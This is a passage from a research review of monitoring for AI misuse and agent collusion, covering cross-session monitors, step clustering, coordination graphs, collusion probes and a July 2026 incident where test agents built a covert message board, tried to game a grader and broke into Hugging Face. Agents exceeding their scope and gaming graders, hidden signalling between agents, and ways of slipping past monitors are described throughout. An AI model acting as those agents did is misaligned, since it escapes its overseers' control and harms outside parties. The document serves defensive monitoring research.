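| Harmless traffic | Monitor | Campaigns caught | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | With stored evidence | 81.1–87.2% | 2.35–3.09% |
| 10 times | Per-transcript | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 100 times | With stored evidence | 65.8% | 1.47% |
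| 100 times | Per-transcript | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 times | With stored evidence | 85.0% | 4.30% |
| 100 times | Per-transcript | About 85% | 9.01% |

The last two rows show the largest benefit. The per-transcript monitor had to interrupt more than twice as many harmless conversations as the monitor that read related transcripts together to catch about 85% of campaigns. Even the lowest false positive rate in the table, about 15 interrupted conversations per thousand, is high for a busy service.

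The study also counted how many harmful steps the attackers completed before the first refusal. With 100 times as much harmless traffic, the time to detection was 25.4 steps with stored evidence and 37.2 without, a reduction of about a third. Part of this reduction comes from catching more campaigns (85.0% with stored evidence and 68.3% without, at the settings compared), because the study counted a missed campaign's full length as its detection time. The figures therefore don't measure how much sooner the alarm came in campaigns that both monitors caught.

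Brown and colleagues report that the advantage persists but narrows as harmless traffic grows very large. The table does not show this directly, because its rows use different false positive rates. One likely reason is that larger clusters contain more extreme scores by chance. If harmless scores are normally distributed, the five highest average about 2.0 standard deviations above the mean in a cluster of 100 and about 2.85 in a cluster of 1,000. The operator then has to raise the threshold to avoid false alarms, so moderate signals from a campaign no longer reach it.

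The sample of attacks is also fairly small, at 50 tasks, so a recall of 65.8% has a standard error of about 7 percentage points. Repeating the test with new harmless traffic does not add new attacks. The comparison between the monitors is probably more precise, because both faced the same kind of stream.

Some of the monitor's gain may come from giving ambiguous requests a second reading rather than from stored evidence. The comparison monitor reads them only once. To separate the two effects, researchers could send the same requests to the second model without any transcripts from other accounts.

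In the study, the monitor flagged harmful requests more often as related activity accumulated in other sessions. Within a single conversation, the rate rose between roughly 2,000 and 8,000 tokens and then stopped rising. The pattern also held for ordinary jailbreaks, which are attempts to talk a model out of its safety rules, because people who attempt them tend to reuse variants of the same text across accounts.

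This suggests that the stored transcripts matter. But some of the difference may come from the second model's instructions, which are to treat matching evidence from several sessions as strong and repetition within one session as weaker.

Six people spent two months trying to defeat successive versions of the monitor, with full access to its scores and clusters. They found that changing vocabulary could scatter a campaign among neighbouring clusters, and that ambiguous examples could stay in memory and keep causing false alarms. Brown and colleagues responded by searching a set of related clusters instead of only the nearest, and by removing duplicates and ranking the stored evidence. In the final report, attackers planted text to mislead the reviewing model in 644 sessions, and the defence caught 82% of them. Any model that reads other people's transcripts is vulnerable to this attack, since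 an attacker can write part of what it reads.

### How far the result carries over

The test covered one kind of misuse, used simulated traffic and relied on a small model from April 2025 for all its judgements. The harmless traffic may also have made the task easier, because much of it was ordinary software work, while the attacks were security exercises that the study's policy forbade. A monitor could therefore do fairly well by recognising security work. But on a real service many customers test the security of their own systems, and refusing them all would be unacceptable. According to its instructions, the reviewing model's policy may block legitimate defensive work.

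*Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* adapted the design of Brown and colleagues into a harder test, adding 11,393 harmless requests for the same pieces of functionality that the attackers needed. The monitor stopped no attacks when it could refuse at most 1% of these requests and 0.5% of unrelated traffic.

The adapted monitor could recognize requests for the relevant functionality, which its scores separated from unrelated traffic with an AUROC of 0.97. But once the researchers removed a telltale phrase that their method had left in the harmless requests, its scores separated attackers from harmless users no better than chance. The test shows the worst case because it deliberately removed every reliable link between an attacker's accounts. Real attackers often leave such links by reusing text, payment cards or network addresses.

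### Giving the reviewer less to read

An operator who has the right transcripts still has to decide how much of them to show the reviewer. Azarafrooz (2026), in *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents*, found that showing the reviewer everything can make detection worse.

The benchmark contains 26 attacks spread over many sessions and 28 harmless scenarios, half of which resemble attacks. Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged each scenario in three ways: by reading each session separately, by reading the full log in order, and by reading a buffer of the 50 items that a simpler program had ranked highest, mainly for how surprising they were. In a second version of the attacks, a stronger model had reworded many of the sessions that looked suspicious on their own.

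| What the model read | Original attacks caught | Reworded attacks caught | Harmless scenarios flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each session alone | 26 of 26 | 14 of 26 | 12 of 28 |
| The full log | 23 of 26 | 13 of 26 | 7 of 28 |
| The 50-item buffer | 25 of 26 | 19 of 26 | 3 of 28 |

On the original attacks, reading one session at a time worked best, because every attack contained at least one session that looked bad by itself. But this method also raised false alarms on 43% of harmless scenarios. After the rewording, 12 attacks no longer contained any such session. When the model read the full log, it caught five of those 12 but missed six attacks that it had caught by reading sessions separately. Long stretches of apparently authorised work made the few remaining oddities look routine.

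The logs fit well within the model's capacity, so it did not miss anything for lack of room. Even when given all the reworded sessions together, it accepted their claims that the work was authorised. The espionage campaign's cover story might have misled a reviewer in the same way.

The model caught more attacks and raised fewer false alarms when it read the buffer than when it read the full log, but the evidence is thin. It caught eight of the reworded attacks with only one of the two inputs, seven with the buffer and one with the full log. If the two methods were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur about 7% of the time. The model also received different instructions when it read the buffer, so the selection of items may not explain the whole gain. Azarafrooz presents the benchmark as a first look that used one company's models and untuned prompts.

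Brown and colleagues similarly show their second model only the most suspicious entries. Both designs risk discarding the ordinary steps that connect the ones they keep. In one attack in Azarafrooz's test, the actor changed identity between sessions. The monitor detected this attack with the full log but missed it with the buffer, probably because the rewording had made the changes unsurprising.

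Operators can also use all three ways of reading together. This caught 21 of the 26 reworded attacks, two more than the buffer alone. But if an alarm from any one of them counts, false alarms add up too.

### Faults that appear in clusters of steps

Agents can go wrong repeatedly without anyone directing them. Dar's system Taxi, which sorts agents' steps into clusters, can reveal habits that recur across otherwise unrelated runs. In its simplest form, it makes one k-means pass over the embeddings of all steps, and a language model names each cluster from a small sample. New steps join the nearest cluster without another language model call, so the method needs little computation even at millions of steps.

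In one case from Taxi's use in production, a user had told an agent to investigate only a designated input. One cluster contained steps from many separate runs in which the agent had gone beyond that input, which showed that it was exceeding its scope systematically. A check of outcomes would have missed this because every run completed its task.

A per-transcript monitor given the limit could also have caught this violation. Dar compares clustering with judging runs by their results, so the case does not prove that the violation was invisible in a single transcript. The advantage of clustering was that nobody had to think of the violation in advance.

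Another case depended more on comparing runs. A search tool was returning no matches for valid search patterns, without giving an error, and the agents reported that they had found nothing. Each transcript looked like an ordinary failed search, and the agents often finished their tasks by other means. The fault became clear only from a large cluster of searches that had all come back empty in the same way. Other clusters revealed an expired credential, a missing program and thousands of steps in which agents rediscovered the same fact.

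These are anecdotes from Taxi's own users, with no count of the faults it missed. Taxi also still needs extra work to handle systems of cooperating agents, which limits its use against coordinated misbehaviour.

One of Dar's analyses shows that the choice of clusters matters a great deal. It covered 10,515 runs in which four agents reviewed 2,737 possible security flaws. Clusters based on embeddings mostly grouped the steps by the subject of the code, such as database queries or web forms, while clusters based on text patterns grouped them by what the agent was doing, such as recovering from an error. Two different models working on the same flaw behaved much more alike (average similarity 0.58) than one model working on two flaws (0.29).

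Clustering by subject therefore tends to group agents with the same assignment, whether or not they are misbehaving. This helps find a campaign whose parts share a target. Clustering by actions is more promising when the parts concern different subjects, or when one bad habit appears in many kinds of work. Dar's system can combine both kinds of cluster in one tree.

The same data also show why someone has to investigate a cluster before blaming the agents. All four agents misjudged 574 of the flaws, when about 120 would be expected if they had erred independently. Nearly half of the 574 came from a single code repository, where the agents' reasoning often looked sound and the benchmark's labels may be wrong.

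Other researchers have started to use agents to do the investigation. *Insights Generator* (Manglik, Kalmath et al., 2026) describes a system of several agents that proposes explanations for failures and tests them across a collection of transcripts. It detected about as many problems as competing methods, but specialists rated its reports highest for depth and evidence. People who used the reports to improve an agent's software raised its performance by 30.4 percentage points. These were task failures, which the agents had no reason to hide. Apollo Research's *All Monitoring Papers* lists agents that examine many transcripts at once as a research direction, and suggests that they could rank transcripts by severity to help reviewers choose what to read first.

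### Would a stronger per-transcript monitor be enough?

A better model reading one transcript at a time would probably close some of the gap, because it might recognise more of the parts of a divided attack. Brown and colleagues' per-transcript monitor already caught 55–75% of campaigns in the main comparison. In a separate experiment on hard tasks, the same model caught only about 20% of divided attacks at modest false positive rates, but nearly all the attacks carried out in one conversation.

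It would also improve the monitor that uses stored evidence, because that monitor relies on per-transcript scores to decide when to call the reviewer. If every part of a campaign scores close to zero, the cluster never reaches its threshold, and the reviewer never sees transcripts that it might have understood together. Clio forms clusters without such scores, so it could find accounts whose conversations all complied with the rules. An operator could combine the two approaches by also sending a random sample of low-scoring clusters for review.

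Brown and colleagues used the same small model for both monitors, which fairly isolates the value of stored evidence. Their comparison does not show whether an operator with a fixed budget should buy a stronger per-transcript monitor or a stronger reviewer. A stronger monitor raises the cost of every request, while a stronger reviewer raises the cost of only the few requests that reach it. A useful experiment would compare the two at equal total cost and include legitimate security work in the harmless traffic.

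Any monitor that reads transcripts one at a time would miss some campaigns. Suppose a harmful project needs three pieces of information, and 1% of a provider's 100,000 accounts ask for each piece for ordinary reasons. A monitor that sees only one request cannot tell from the text whether it came from the attacker or from one of the about 1,000 harmless accounts that asked for the same piece. If the requests are independent, only one account in a million would ask for all three by chance, so a reviewer who sees the three together has much stronger evidence. In practice that evidence would be weaker, because people who work on a subject often need several related pieces.

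That evidence disappears if the three requests come from unlinked accounts. The reviewer then has about 1,000 requests for each piece and no way to tell which three belong together. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* measured a version of this problem using a monitor that had perfect information about what each request would provide. The monitor stopped every attack, but only by refusing about 22% of the matching harmless requests. A hypothetical monitor that also had information about which answers would end up with the same person stopped every attack without refusing any harmless requests.

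A monitor cannot find that missing link by reading the transcripts better. A company that runs its own fleet can usually record the link in advance, but a provider that serves the public has to infer it from its customers' behaviour.

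## Finding agents that act together

Suppose one agent exports customer records, a second changes a firewall rule and a third deletes old logs, and all three contact the same obscure server within ten minutes. Clustering their transcripts by content would probably not group them, because they cover different subjects. A monitor can detect connections like this from event records, without judging the content of any transcript.

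### Building a coordination graph

A coordination graph shows agents as points, with a line between any two that the event records connect. The simplest way to build one is to list the agents that accessed each file, server or account, then connect the agents that appear on the same list. More lines can be added based on the messages agents exchange and the timing of their actions.

| Connection | When to draw a line | A harmless explanation |
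|---|---|---|
| Shared file | Both agents wrote to it, or one wrote and the other read | Every agent uses the file |
| Shared target | Both contacted the same outside server or account | The service is popular |
| Message | One agent received text from the other | One delegated work to the other |
| Timing | Both acted within the same minute | The same scheduler started both |

A file that one agent writes and another reads works as a message, so operators should record the link between the two agents, even if they have no official way to communicate.

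Rare connections should count for more. One way is to give each shared file a weight of $-\log_2 p$, where $p$ is the share of agents that opened it. In a fleet of 1,000, a settings file that 900 agents opened adds about 0.15 to the strength of the line between any two of them, while a file that only two agents opened adds about 9.

In a large fleet, a single line between two agents is weak evidence that they are acting together. If chance alone joins 0.1% of pairs, 1,000 agents will have about 500 accidental lines. Accidental groups of three in which every pair is joined are much rarer. There are about 166 million possible groups of three, and each has a one-in-a-billion chance of being fully joined by accident, so the operator would expect about 0.17 such groups. This calculation assumes that accidental lines are independent, which may be false if one popular file joins hundreds of agents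 at once.

### Do two agents coincide more often than chance?

Suppose agents A and B each uploaded something in 30 of the 600 minutes of a ten-hour day, and nine of those minutes were the same. If the uploads fell at random, the agents would share an average of $30 \times 30/600 = 1.5$ minutes. The probability of sharing at least $x$ is

$$P(X \ge x) = \sum_{k=x}^{\min(a,b)} \frac{\binom{a}{k}\binom{N-a}{b-k}}{\binom{N}{b}}$$

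where $N$ is the number of minutes and $a$ and $b$ are the numbers in which each agent was active. For nine shared minutes, the probability is about 1 in 255,000. The same formula works for shared files if $N$ is the number of files.

That would be strong evidence if the operator had suspected A and B beforehand. But 1,000 agents form 499,500 pairs, so a search through all of them would find about two such coincidences. To keep the chance of any false link to 1%, the operator could require 12 shared minutes instead of nine.

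A more serious problem is that agents don't upload at random times. If a scheduler confines both agents' uploads to the same 100 minutes of the day, they will share $30 \times 30/100 = 9$ minutes on average by chance, so that much overlap wouldn't suggest they are acting together.

To check whether agents A and B are active at the same times only because of their schedules, an operator can compare A's Monday with B's Tuesday, A's Tuesday with B's Thursday, and so on. Twenty working days give 380 mismatched pairs, which keep each agent's daily pattern but remove any coordination between them. If A and B overlap no more on matching days than on mismatched ones, their schedules explain the overlap. The comparison doesn't account for one-off causes, such as an outage that made every agent retry at once. To rule those out, the operator has to look at what other agents did on the same day.

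### Copies that act alike

Copies of one model naturally act alike, so ordinary tests of chance falsely indicate coordination. The right baseline is the overlap in activity between independent copies, which the operator measures by giving the same task to copies that cannot communicate with one another.

Suppose three of 200 isolated pairs overlap at least as much as A and B do. The estimated probability of so much overlap without contact is then $(3+1)/(200+1)$, or 2%. With 200 isolated pairs, the estimate can't fall below 0.5% even if none of them overlap that much, which is far too coarse for searching half a million pairs. It makes sense to shortlist pairs with the tests that need less computation, then check the shortlist with isolated copies.

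The operator can also rerun the suspected agents with communication between them blocked. *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (Rose, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2026) first defines collusion as harmful action that would not have happened if the agents had not communicated. It then uses a weaker definition, based on correlation, because investigators cannot always rerun events. A company that owns its fleet often can, but it would need several reruns because agents rarely behave the same way twice.

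Agents that pass these tests can still be harmful, because isolated copies will share any misbehaviour common to the whole fleet. Two agents that fail may be working together as instructed. The tests can show that agents are connected, but someone still has to judge what the agents used the connection for.

### Detection from logs alone

All the methods so far need only event records, so they can be used when the agents belong to different companies and no one can inspect every model. Ghanem (2026) designs a monitor for this situation in *Steganalysis of Adaptive Covert Collusion in Tool-Using Agent Populations*. In one example, suppliers' agents on a procurement platform secretly agree on who will win each auction. They can signal through the phrasing or timing of a bid, without an explicit message.

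The monitor combines five kinds of evidence: dependence between agents' outputs and later outcomes, a test that shuffles the agents' identities, changes in wording, timing, and patterns of tool calls. It measures dependence with mutual information:

$$I(X;Y) = \sum_{x,y} p(x,y)\,\log_2 \frac{p(x,y)}{p(x)\,p(y)}$$

Suppose supplier A opens half its bids with a greeting, and supplier B withdraws from exactly those auctions. The mutual information between the greeting and the withdrawal is 1 bit. It falls to 0.19 bits if B's withdrawals match A's greetings only 75% of the time, and to zero if the two are unrelated. The monitor can therefore detect a signal without knowing what the greeting means.

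The shuffling test reassigns outcomes among the agents many times and measures how many standard deviations the real arrangement lies from the shuffled average. The test is valid only if the agents would be interchangeable if they weren't colluding. An agent that writes code is not interchangeable with one that approves it, so an operator should shuffle outcomes only among agents with the same job.

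Ghanem also derives a limit on any monitor of this kind:

$$\text{recall} \le \alpha + \sqrt{\varepsilon/2}$$

Here $\alpha$ is the false positive rate and $\varepsilon$ is the relative entropy between innocent and colluding behaviour, a measure of how different they look in the logs. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.005 for one decision and the false positive rate is 1%, no test can catch more than 6% of cases of collusion. Over 100 independent decisions, $\varepsilon$ adds up to 0.5 and the limit rises to 51%, though a real monitor might fall well short of that. Ghanem has not yet run the planned experiments, so this design has no measured detection rate.

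Mohsin and Rahman (2026), in *What Do Collusion Probes Read?*, tested simpler monitors that read agents' public messages. They simulated committees of three to eight agents, some of which had secret instructions to push the group towards the option the evidence did not support. At a 1% false positive rate, text classifiers and language-model judges caught between 10% and 25% of attempts before the vote. In 57% of attempts, no colluder had publicly argued for the option they were told to push by then, so these monitors had little to detect.

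A monitor's score also depends on when it is tested. A rule that simply looked for votes for the secret target had an AUROC of 0.990 after the vote but detected nothing before it. A monitor can therefore appear excellent because the test data include the result of the collusion.

When a reviewer suspects from the logs that some agents are acting as a group, they can read those agents' transcripts together. *Red-Teaming Multi-Agent Attacks for Loss-of-Control Risks* (2026) treats joint reading as a best case for the monitor, because the monitor is assumed to know already which agents are working together.

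### Detection from the agents' internals

An operator that runs the models itself can also inspect their activations, the numbers they compute internally. This is especially useful when agents pass these numbers directly to each other instead of writing text, because the transcript then does not contain their messages.

*Beyond the Transcript* (Kaur, Chari and colleagues, 2026) studied this channel in a simulated auction where a cartel tried to keep bids low. It compared six conditions: independent bidding, an ordinary numeric message, collusion in public text, a collusive numeric code, the same code replaced by an ordinary message, and a blocked message.

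Their monitor checks in turn whether a numeric message is unusual, whether it changes the receiver's bids, and whether it activates rare internal features. For the second check, it compares the probabilities of different bids when the message arrives, $p$, with those in a matched run without it, $q$:

$$S = \max\left(0,\; \mathbb{E}_q[\text{bid}] - \mathbb{E}_p[\text{bid}]\right) + 5\,D_{\text{KL}}(p \,\|\, q)$$

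The first term measures how far the message lowers the average bid, and the second measures any change in the distribution of bids. Suppose a bidder is equally likely to offer 100 or 110 credits without the message, and the message raises the chance of offering 100 to 90%. The average bid falls by 4 credits, the second term is $5 \times 0.37$, and the score is 5.8.

The monitor's mean AUROC was 0.993 when both agents came from the same model family, and 0.854 when they came from different families and software had to translate one model's numbers for the other. Both figures include collusion in public text as well as in hidden messages, so they do not measure how well the monitor detects hidden messages alone.

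A further test did count only hidden messages. It used 25 to 100 bidders, all running the small model Qwen3-0.6B, and the AUROC was at least 0.917 in every setting. But each setting had only 2 to 12 held-out groups of runs. The performance came mostly from the comparison with matched runs, which on its own scored 1.000 in every setting, while the check for unusual messages never scored above 0.667.

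The result is good evidence for using matched runs, but an operator would need a matched run for every decision it checks. The test also gave the monitor a list of which agents had exchanged messages, so with 100 bidders it had only 10 or 20 exchanges to examine among 9,900 possible directed pairs. Kaur and colleagues also planted the collusive code and told the receivers to interpret it, so the study does not show how well the monitor would detect a code that agents invented themselves.

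#### Five ways to combine activations

Rose and colleagues also used activations, but in agents that communicated through text. They simulated four-agent committees in which two agents had secret instructions to collude, and trained a probe to score how much each agent's activations resembled a colluder's. They then compared five ways of judging the whole group.

The researchers tested how well the methods transferred, without retraining, to six new kinds of task, including code review and stock recommendations. They also used a blackjack game in which one agent hid information about the cards in ordinary table talk. In a final test, two agents reviewed each other's work and sometimes approved it without being able to verify it, though nobody had told them to collude.

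The table gives AUROCs, with ranges across four models for the first two tests. The last test used only Qwen3-32B.

| Method | What it measures | New tasks | Hidden signals | No instruction to collude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peak Suspicion | The highest agent score | 0.56–0.90 | 0.74–1.00 | 0.49 |
| Deception Split | The gap between the top two scores and the rest | 0.65–0.92 | 0.40–0.99 | 0.51 |
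| Asymmetry Probe | The average, spread and split of the scores | 0.64–0.93 | 0.65–1.00 | 0.50 |
| Sorted Concatenation | All the activations, in order of agent score | 0.62–0.89 | 0.77–1.00 | 0.73 |
| Activation Alignment | The average similarity between pairs of agents | 0.48–0.73 | 0.76–1.00 | 0.64 |

Activation Alignment is the only method that directly measures the relation between each pair of agents. It detected hidden signals well but transferred poorly to the other tasks. No method was best on every task, which is consistent with the earlier result that the right way to combine scores depends on how the signal is spread.

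Detectors with high AUROCs could also perform poorly at strict thresholds. On Llama-3.1-70B, the best method caught only 38% of collusion on new tasks at a 1% false positive rate. Activation Alignment caught all the hidden signalling at the same nominal rate, but the test included only 20 harmless games. Even with no false alarms in 20 games, the actual false positive rate could be as high as 14%.

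Detection was harder with larger groups on the new tasks. When Rose and colleagues used eight agents instead of four, with Qwen3-32B, the AUROCs on these tasks ranged from 0.42 to 0.74. Detection of hidden signals remained nearly perfect.

#### Instruction or decision?

In Rose and colleagues' training data, every colluder had received an instruction to collude and no honest agent had. A probe could therefore do well by detecting the instruction. Mohsin and Rahman tested this by adding agents that received the same instruction and refused it. A probe trained the same way as Rose and colleagues' could not distinguish colluders from refusers (AUROC 0.46).

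When the training data included agents that refused, the probe reached an AUROC of 1.00, which seemed to solve the problem. But its AUROC fell to 0.61 when the researchers removed the instruction and the private messages from the agents' context and scored the same public messages again. They then trained another probe on agents that had all received the same prompt and chosen for themselves whether to join. This probe still had an AUROC of 0.73 without the instruction, so activations contain some information about the decision. Used as a monitor, it caught 45% of attempts at a 1% false positive rate.

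The study also tested a scan for groups of unknown size. For each possible group $C$ among $n$ agents, it compares the group's average score with everyone else's:

$$S(C) = \frac{\bar{x}_C - \bar{x}_{\text{rest}}}{\sqrt{1/|C| + 1/(n-|C|)}}$$

For each group size, the best group consists of the highest-scoring agents, so a scan of eight agents has to check seven groups instead of 254. The scan identified the colluders exactly, but mostly because the scores showed which agents had received the instruction.

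A probe that detects instructions can still help an operator find one that an outsider has slipped into an agent's input. Mohsin and Rahman also trained a collusive goal into some agents' weights, with no instruction in any prompt, and a probe separated these agents from honestly trained ones with an AUROC of 0.995. However, the threshold from the earlier tests flagged 21–28% of harmless runs, so an operator would have to recalibrate it.

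Collusion is hardest to assess when nobody asked the agents to collude. Mohsin and Rahman's probe did no better than guessing on published records of agents approving each other's work. A simple word-based classifier had an AUROC of 0.89 on the same records because the agents discussed the collusion openly. In Rose and colleagues' version of the situation, a judge found collusive reasoning in the agents' written justifications and reflections for only 2 of 229 rounds. The classifier read the agents' messages to each other, which may explain much of the difference. Some agents may also just have shown poor judgement, so it is unclear how many of the 229 rounds involved deliberate collusion.

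### What market regulators do

Competition authorities have long looked for coordination among firms whose private discussions they cannot see. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) describes the statistical screens these authorities use. In electricity markets, regulators look for unusually similar prices, sudden breaks in pricing patterns, and producers withholding capacity together. In public procurement, they examine the spread of bids and whether firms take turns winning.

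Relative spread is the standard deviation divided by the mean. Bids of 85, 100 and 118 have a relative spread of 16%, while bids of 100, 101 and 102 have one of 1%. The second set might come from a cartel whose losing members bid just above the agreed winner. An operator could apply the same screen to the scores of several agents that are supposed to review a piece of code independently. Copies of one model would probably give similar scores even without coordinating, so the operator would again need isolated copies for comparison.

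Suppose four equally competitive firms bid for 12 contracts and the wins rotate, with each firm winning exactly one of the first four, one of the next four and one of the last four. The probability of this by chance is $(4!/4^4)^3$, or about 1 in 1,200. Among AI agents, the same pattern might simply come from a load balancer, a program that shares out work.

Idowu and colleagues cite other useful experience from regulators, including screens that still work when only some of the bidders collude and machine-learning models that transfer from one country's cartels to another's. They also describe using cheap, frequent screens to flag suspicious cases for a slower forensic audit. Operators could use coordination graphs in the same way, with a person or a stronger model auditing the flagged groups.

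But market screens rely on conditions that agent fleets often lack. Competing firms are supposed to set their bids independently, so coordination is suspicious in itself, whereas many agents are supposed to cooperate. Authorities can train models on past cartel cases, while operators have few confirmed cases of collusion among deployed agents. Authorities also get help from insiders. The truck maker MAN, for example, revealed a European price cartel in exchange for immunity from a fine of about €1.2 billion.

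Firms are also easier to hold responsible than AI agents. An investigator can trace a cartel's decisions to particular people, but tracing a joint outcome to one agent or to a particular part of its training is much harder. And since a developer can easily copy or slightly alter an agent, the agent that an audit identifies may no longer exist under the same name.

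## The 2026 OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The incident is the best-documented case of agents acting together without permission, so it is useful for comparing what different kinds of monitoring detected or could have detected.

Two detailed accounts of the incident appeared on 26 August. One is OpenAI's own technical report. The other, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), examines what the agents did and why. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI studying about 1,300 transcripts and a copy of the agents' messages. OpenAI did not pay them but gave them free use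 of its models, and it could redact non-public information from their report.

### What the agents did

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can break into software by using a specified weakness. Each agent worked in its own sandbox, with no internet access and no permitted way to contact the others. The agents could install software by downloading packages from a shared repository called Artifactory. Some discovered that they could also leave text there for others to read, and agents began using the repository as a message board.

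OpenAI launched tens of thousands of these agents starting on 7 July. About 1,200 used the board between 8 and 13 July and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Wijk and colleagues estimate that 95% of the agents involved ran an unreleased research model and the rest ran GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model.

Many of the agents had tasks that were probably impossible. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks discussed on the board came from those 198. Within hours, agents worked out how to produce correct answers without solving the tasks, but they believed the grader would also check how they got those answers. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the grader worked. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company's grader did not check how agents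 got their answers, so the attack did not improve their scores.

The agents divided up the work. One agent sent about 10% of all assignments on the board while it was active, and 9 of 30 randomly sampled agents had received work that originated with it. Early on 11 July, an agent found a way to extract data from Hugging Face, and hundreds of others switched to the attack within hours. Of the 533 agents that had already been on the board for at least four hours, more than 90% joined the attack.

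### The warning signs

OpenAI had several signs of trouble before it stopped the agents.

| Date | Sign | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team noticed an agent using a message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | The leaders of the July response were not aware of the board |
| 27 June | A security tool detected a port sweep, in which a program tries many network connections to find open ones | Responders traced it to ExploitGym and the message board, but on-call staff advised that the run need not stop |
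| 4–5 July | Heavy agent activity made the repository unavailable, and an alert followed | Responders found that someone had gained administrator control. They rebuilt the repository, which erased the board, and tests resumed on 7 July |
| 16–17 July | Hugging Face announced a break-in | OpenAI contacted it as a customer, to ask whether the break-in affected OpenAI's data |
| 19 July | A security tool flagged unusual requests from the repository's accounts | Responders began stopping the runs five and a half hours later, and connected them to Hugging Face the next day |

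The time to detection depends on which alert is treated as the detection. Agents first used the repository to reach the internet on 26 May. The port-sweep alert came 32 days later, two weeks before agents took any data from Hugging Face. The alert that finally led OpenAI to stop the runs came eight days after the first theft. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company had both missed warning signs and failed to act on them.

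Detection worked on 27 June, and the responders identified the message board. Eight days later, the people leading the response to the outage did not know that the board existed or why it mattered. If the June responders had attached their finding to the repository's records, as the principle of knowledge management recommends, the July responders could have found it when they looked up the repository. Instead, the July responders erased the board without understanding it, and agents built a new one the day after testing resumed.

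OpenAI does not explain why the on-call staff let the June run continue. One likely reason is that ExploitGym asks agents to hack, so a port sweep could have looked like part of the task. No task required agents to message each other, so in a test like this, coordination can be a clearer sign of misbehaviour than hacking.

### What the repository's records held

OpenAI reports no alert from its security tools between 5 and 19 July, a period that includes the whole attack. The alerts before and after came from ordinary security monitoring, which looked for suspicious network traffic, failing services and misused accounts. These alerts are therefore some evidence that watching activity is useful, but they do not test the methods for detecting coordination described in the previous section.

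The repository contained plenty of data that those methods could have used. Within three hours of the first message on the new board, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By 20 July, the folder containing the board had about 20 million entries. Wijk and colleagues inspected a sample of the entries that were not messages, and fewer than 5% looked like normal use of the repository. Comparing the number of new entries per hour with a good baseline would very probably have raised an alarm.

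A good baseline might have been hard to get. Agents first wrote a file to the repository on 20 April, so a baseline built in June would have included weeks of misuse. In July, the rebuilt repository's history contained no misuse, but it also contained almost no normal activity. A simple rule against agents writing to a store meant for downloads would not have needed a baseline, provided normal downloads did not create similar entries.

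A coordination graph would also have needed records detailed enough to show which agents used the folder. Every agent could use the repository, so connecting all its users would have revealed nothing. If OpenAI had launched 30,000 agents, about 4% of them would have used the folder, giving it a weight of 4.6 on the $-\log_2 p$ scale. A repository that every agent uses has a weight of zero.

Attributing the activity to particular agents would have been difficult because many research runs shared one repository credential by design. OpenAI removed that credential after the outage, but agents then found they could create message folders without logging in. The agents also had trouble identifying one another. After one agent accidentally impersonated another on 13 July, they began signing important messages cryptographically, and 19 of them had published keys by the end of the day.

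#### Finding the participants

The investigation gives a useful comparison of two ways to find a campaign's members. OpenAI first gave the outside researchers about 285 transcripts, found by searching for signs of the intrusion, such as mentions of the weaknesses the agents had used. These contained only about 30% of the attack activity. OpenAI then searched for transcripts that mentioned the board's folder and the prefix agents put on their messages. This search found 1,196 transcripts, including some from the first set.

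To check the combined set, Wijk and colleagues took 100 random messages from the board and looked for the agents that had written them. They found the agents for 99 of the messages. The method is much like geo-chaining, with a folder as the location. It worked very well here, but the investigators already knew which folder to search. The result is better evidence that activity records can help find the rest of a known campaign than that they can help discover a new one.

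The board also preserved evidence that was missing from the transcripts. For six of the 99 messages, the investigators could identify the agent but not the action that sent the message, mostly because the transcript ended too early or a restart had erased part of it. An operator with only the transcripts would not have known that these messages existed.

The transcripts did not give the time of each action, so Wijk and colleagues estimated it from moments when an agent happened to see a clock. In tests, the median error was 12 seconds, but the largest was about nine hours. Recording each event with a timestamp would have made these estimates unnecessary.

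#### Links between runs and companies

On 19 July, agents running another unreleased model in a separate evaluation found key material that earlier agents had left in the repository and used it to regain administrator control. The campaign had in effect passed to a different model, a week after many of the first agents had stopped. A transcript from the second run would show an agent finding a key, but an investigator would need the repository's history to learn where the key came from.

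OpenAI and Hugging Face connected their investigations by matching records. On 20 July, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored with an outside service. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials during its own response, and its investigators had come across the address of OpenAI's repository and the same storage account. The contact on 17 July had not revealed the connection, and each company had only part of the evidence until they compared these details.

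### What a per-transcript monitor could have caught

OpenAI had mainly monitored agents' reasoning when staff used models to write code, and did not monitor it in these research runs. The incident therefore does not show whether transcript monitoring would have succeeded, though OpenAI makes two claims that it would have.

In preliminary experiments on transcripts from the incident, OpenAI found that auto-review, a feature of its coding product Codex, would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in every run it tested. Auto-review uses another model to check any tool call that needs special permission before the call runs, and can block the call or ask the user to confirm it. OpenAI also claims that its present reasoning monitor would have caught the early activity and paged the security team more than a day before the breach.

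Both claims are plausible because the agents were open about what they were doing. Many wrote in their reasoning that Hugging Face was outside the scope of their task, then carried on. *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, argues that any reasonable monitoring would have caught the agents.

The number of agents also helps. Suppose a monitor had been so poor that it caught only 1% of the 700 attackers. If its errors were independent, the chance of at least one alarm would still have been

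$$1 - 0.99^{700} = 99.9\%$$

Copies of one model behave alike, so the errors would not be independent and the true chance would be lower. Even so, hundreds of agents did things that a single transcript could reveal, and one alarm might have been enough if someone had followed it up. The incident is therefore weak evidence that operators need to pool faint signals from many transcripts.

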